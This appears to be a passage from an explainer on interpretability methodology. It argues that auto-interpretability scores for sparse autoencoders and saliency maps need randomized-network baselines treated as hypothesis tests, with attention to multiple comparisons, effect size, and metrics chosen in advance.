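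Averaging the scores can even rank a random model above a trained one. Suppose half of a trained model's latents respond to single words and score 0.9, while the other half respond to abstract themes that are hard to describe and score 0.5. The trained model averages 0.7. A random model whose latents all respond loosely to single words and score 0.75 would rank higher. The original weight test had a similar flaw, since maps of pure noise got the best possible score.

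Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has recovered features the model learned and uses in its computation. They don't claim that trained models' features are worthless, and equal scores wouldn't prove it, because two dictionaries can get the same average from quite different latents. They recommend routine random baselines, together with measures of how abstract the features are. Interventions offer another kind of evidence. If switching off a "legal language" latent makes a trained model worse at continuing contracts and at little else, the model was using that latent. A random transformer can't produce this result because it can't continue contracts.

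### A random network as the null hypothesis

Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* for treating randomized-network controls as statistical hypothesis tests. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a common analysis found signs of activity in a dead salmon because it tested thousands of positions without correcting for the number of tests.

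In a test of this kind, the null hypothesis might be that a trained network scores no better than a network that has learned nothing. Many random networks then provide the range of scores to expect by chance:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With one random network, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however large the contrast. With five, as in *GNN-VIEW*, the minimum is 0.17, and reaching the customary 0.05 takes 19.

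The multiple-comparisons problem illustrated by the dead salmon study also arises when researchers test latents one by one. Suppose they call a latent interpretable if it scores above a threshold that only 5 per cent of latents from random networks exceed. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, about 500 would qualify by chance. If 800 latents from the trained network qualify, as many as five in eight of them might be no better than those that qualify in a random network.

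The explanation a test can exclude depends on how the network is randomized. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping a language model's learned word vectors and randomizing only the layers above them tests whether training those layers mattered.

A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference. Saini and Manikandan compared two ways of combining the farms' weights by how closely the resulting SmoothGrad maps matched those of the original network. With 380 images, even the small difference between 0.669 and 0.659 had a p-value below 0.0001. At another setting, an equally significant difference favored the other method, and they reasonably concluded that neither had a consistent advantage.

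A formal test also cannot correct for a poor score. Measured by cosine similarity, the map from Angelakis's transformer seems to persist after its learned weights are randomized, and adding more random networks would only make that misleading result more precise. The average auto-interpretability score has the same weakness if single-word latents dominate it. Researchers who choose the score after seeing the results can often get the conclusion they prefer. They can guard against this by choosing the score in advance and checking it on two cases with a known answer, such as an equivalent network with renumbered units and a network with random weights.
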